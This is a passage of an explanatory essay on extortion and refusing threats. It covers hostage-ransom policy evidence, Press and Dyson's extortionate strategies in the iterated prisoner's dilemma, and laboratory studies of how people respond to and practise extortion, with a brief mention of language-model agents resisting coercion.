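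Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing them doesn't end it, because some groups may take hostages for reasons unrelated to ransom, while others start only once ransoms are large. Refusing would then keep the second group from starting but leave a steady number of kidnappings that no ransom policy could prevent.

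### What does refusing cost the hostages?

Loertscher and Milton report that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. New America found a similar gap among the 130 Westerners kidnapped by al-Qaeda and its affiliates. More than three-quarters of them went free, but only two of the eight Americans did. It also found that more French hostages died after France began moving towards a policy of refusal in 2010.

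If the policy caused the whole gap between 12% and 47%, refusing would have to prevent about 74% of kidnappings just to keep the number of deaths the same. The highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, that concessions encourage 87% more kidnappings, implies that refusing prevents about 47% of kidnappings.

This calculation probably makes refusing look worse than it is. The two estimates come from different sets of kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks jihadists' hatred of the US explains much of the gap in killings. Ransoms also buy weapons, which kill people who were never hostages. But the calculation shows why deterring some kidnappers isn't enough to justify a government's refusal to pay.

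### Extortion in a repeated game

In a laboratory, researchers can control the payoffs and observe every move. Much of the experimental work on extortion uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Blair and Victor each get 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Blair can fix the relation between their average payoffs, whatever Victor does. If *B* and *V* are those averages over a long game, she can enforce

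*B* − 1 = *χ*(*V* − 1),

where *χ* is the "extortion factor". Both players get 1 if they always defect, so the equation means that Blair's gain over mutual defection is always *χ* times Victor's. To do this, she only has to remember the last round. In their example *χ* is 3, and she cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Probability that Blair cooperates |
|---|---|
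| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Blair cooperated and Victor defected | 1/2 |
| Blair defected and Victor cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose Victor always cooperates. After a round in which Blair cooperated, she switches to defecting with probability 2/13. After a round in which she defected, she switches back with probability 7/26. In the long run, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Victor averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round, and Blair averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. Her gain of 2.73 over mutual defection is three times his gain of 0.91.

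The same relation holds if he resists:

| What Victor does | Blair's average | Victor's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Victor does best by cooperating every time, even though Blair gets most of the benefit. If Victor cares only about his own payoff and keeps making small changes to raise it, he will tend to move towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an opponent using an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the player ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59, while his opponent scored about 3.94. Press and Dyson haven't proved that this always happens.

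Blair can't be too greedy, though. As she raises the extortion factor, Victor's best payoff falls towards the 1 he can get by defecting, so he has less reason to cooperate.

Despite its name, this strategy is an offer under the unresponsive-target test. If Blair believed that Victor would always defect or always cooperate, she would defect, giving him 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Her extortionate strategy gives him at least 1 on average and as much as 1.91. She is driving a hard bargain, like the seller who asks 5.50 for an item worth 6.

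Press and Dyson compare the game to an ultimatum game if Victor realizes that Blair might change her strategy. He can refuse to cooperate, at a cost to both of them, in the hope that she will settle for less. If she has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing. Her strategy therefore gains from Victor if he responds to his own payoffs, and he can improve on her terms only if she responds to her own payoffs.

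### How do people respond to extortion?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They didn't tell the students how many rounds there would be or that the opponent was a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the payoffs in euros were a tenth of the values above, so mutual cooperation earned each side 30 cents a round.

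Each student faced one of four programs. Two were extortionate, and the stronger one used the same extortion factor of 3 as the example above. The other two were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to earn more than the student.

| Program | Approximate earnings per round if the student always cooperates | Actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 37 cents | 19.2 cents |
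| Mildly extortionate | 33 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, while only one of the 30 students facing generous ones never did.

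The students lost money by resisting. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Students facing that program earned about 13 cents a round on average, but could have earned about 19 by always cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues think that many students were willing to lose money to resist unfair treatment, and more than half said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced them. But students could have produced much the same result by copying the program's last move. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The generous programs opened by cooperating and always returned cooperation, whereas the extortionate ones opened by defecting and never cooperated after the student had defected. A student who copied the last move would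 therefore end up cooperating with a generous program but soon fall into mutual defection with an extortionate one, even without noticing that it was taking an unfair share.

The students may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) raises this possibility. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) conclude, contrary to Hilbe and colleagues, that extortion can earn more than generosity. If slow learning is the explanation, people do respond to an extortioner's incentives, but gradually. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30% in the first ten rounds to 40% in the last ten, an increase that could be due to chance. Slow learning doesn't easily explain why the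 students cooperated so much more with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as well.

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), language-model agents that rejected a request despite coercion usually named the coercion and said it had no bearing on their assessment. The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues adds little evidence on refusing threats, because they told their models which threats to give in to.

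### Do extortioners back down?

Testing whether resistance changes an extortioner's behaviour requires people on both sides, because a program with a fixed strategy can't adapt. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This suggests that incentives affect whether extortion lasts, though they didn't stop people from trying it.

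Punishment doesn't always make an extortioner more cooperative. In the experiment reported in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played 49 rounds, and some could earn a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, although they would have earned more by cooperating fully. The extortioners were no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

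Not counting the bonus, these extortioners earned less than the generous players in a version of the game without one. The bonus made extortion worthwhile despite the punishment, so their persistence doesn't show that they ignored incentives. A kidnapper who gains publicity from a killing, or a racketeer whose fires frighten the neighbours, may likewise ignore a refusal because carrying out the threat benefits them.

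Extortioners can also do well when they have more power than their partners. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* included a version of the game in which the more powerful player could replace a partner. The researchers classified 13 of the 29 powerful players as extortionate. These players earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1 cents. The other 16 earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners. The extortionate players' partners cooperated at least as often as the other players' partners.

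These partners may have been less willing to resist because they could be replaced, as a shopkeeper might be if Blair could have him thrown off the street. But the researchers classified players as extortionate based on their behavior, rather than assigning them to that role at random. Some powerful players may have become extortionate because their partners were unusually compliant, in which case the extra earnings were partly due to those partners.
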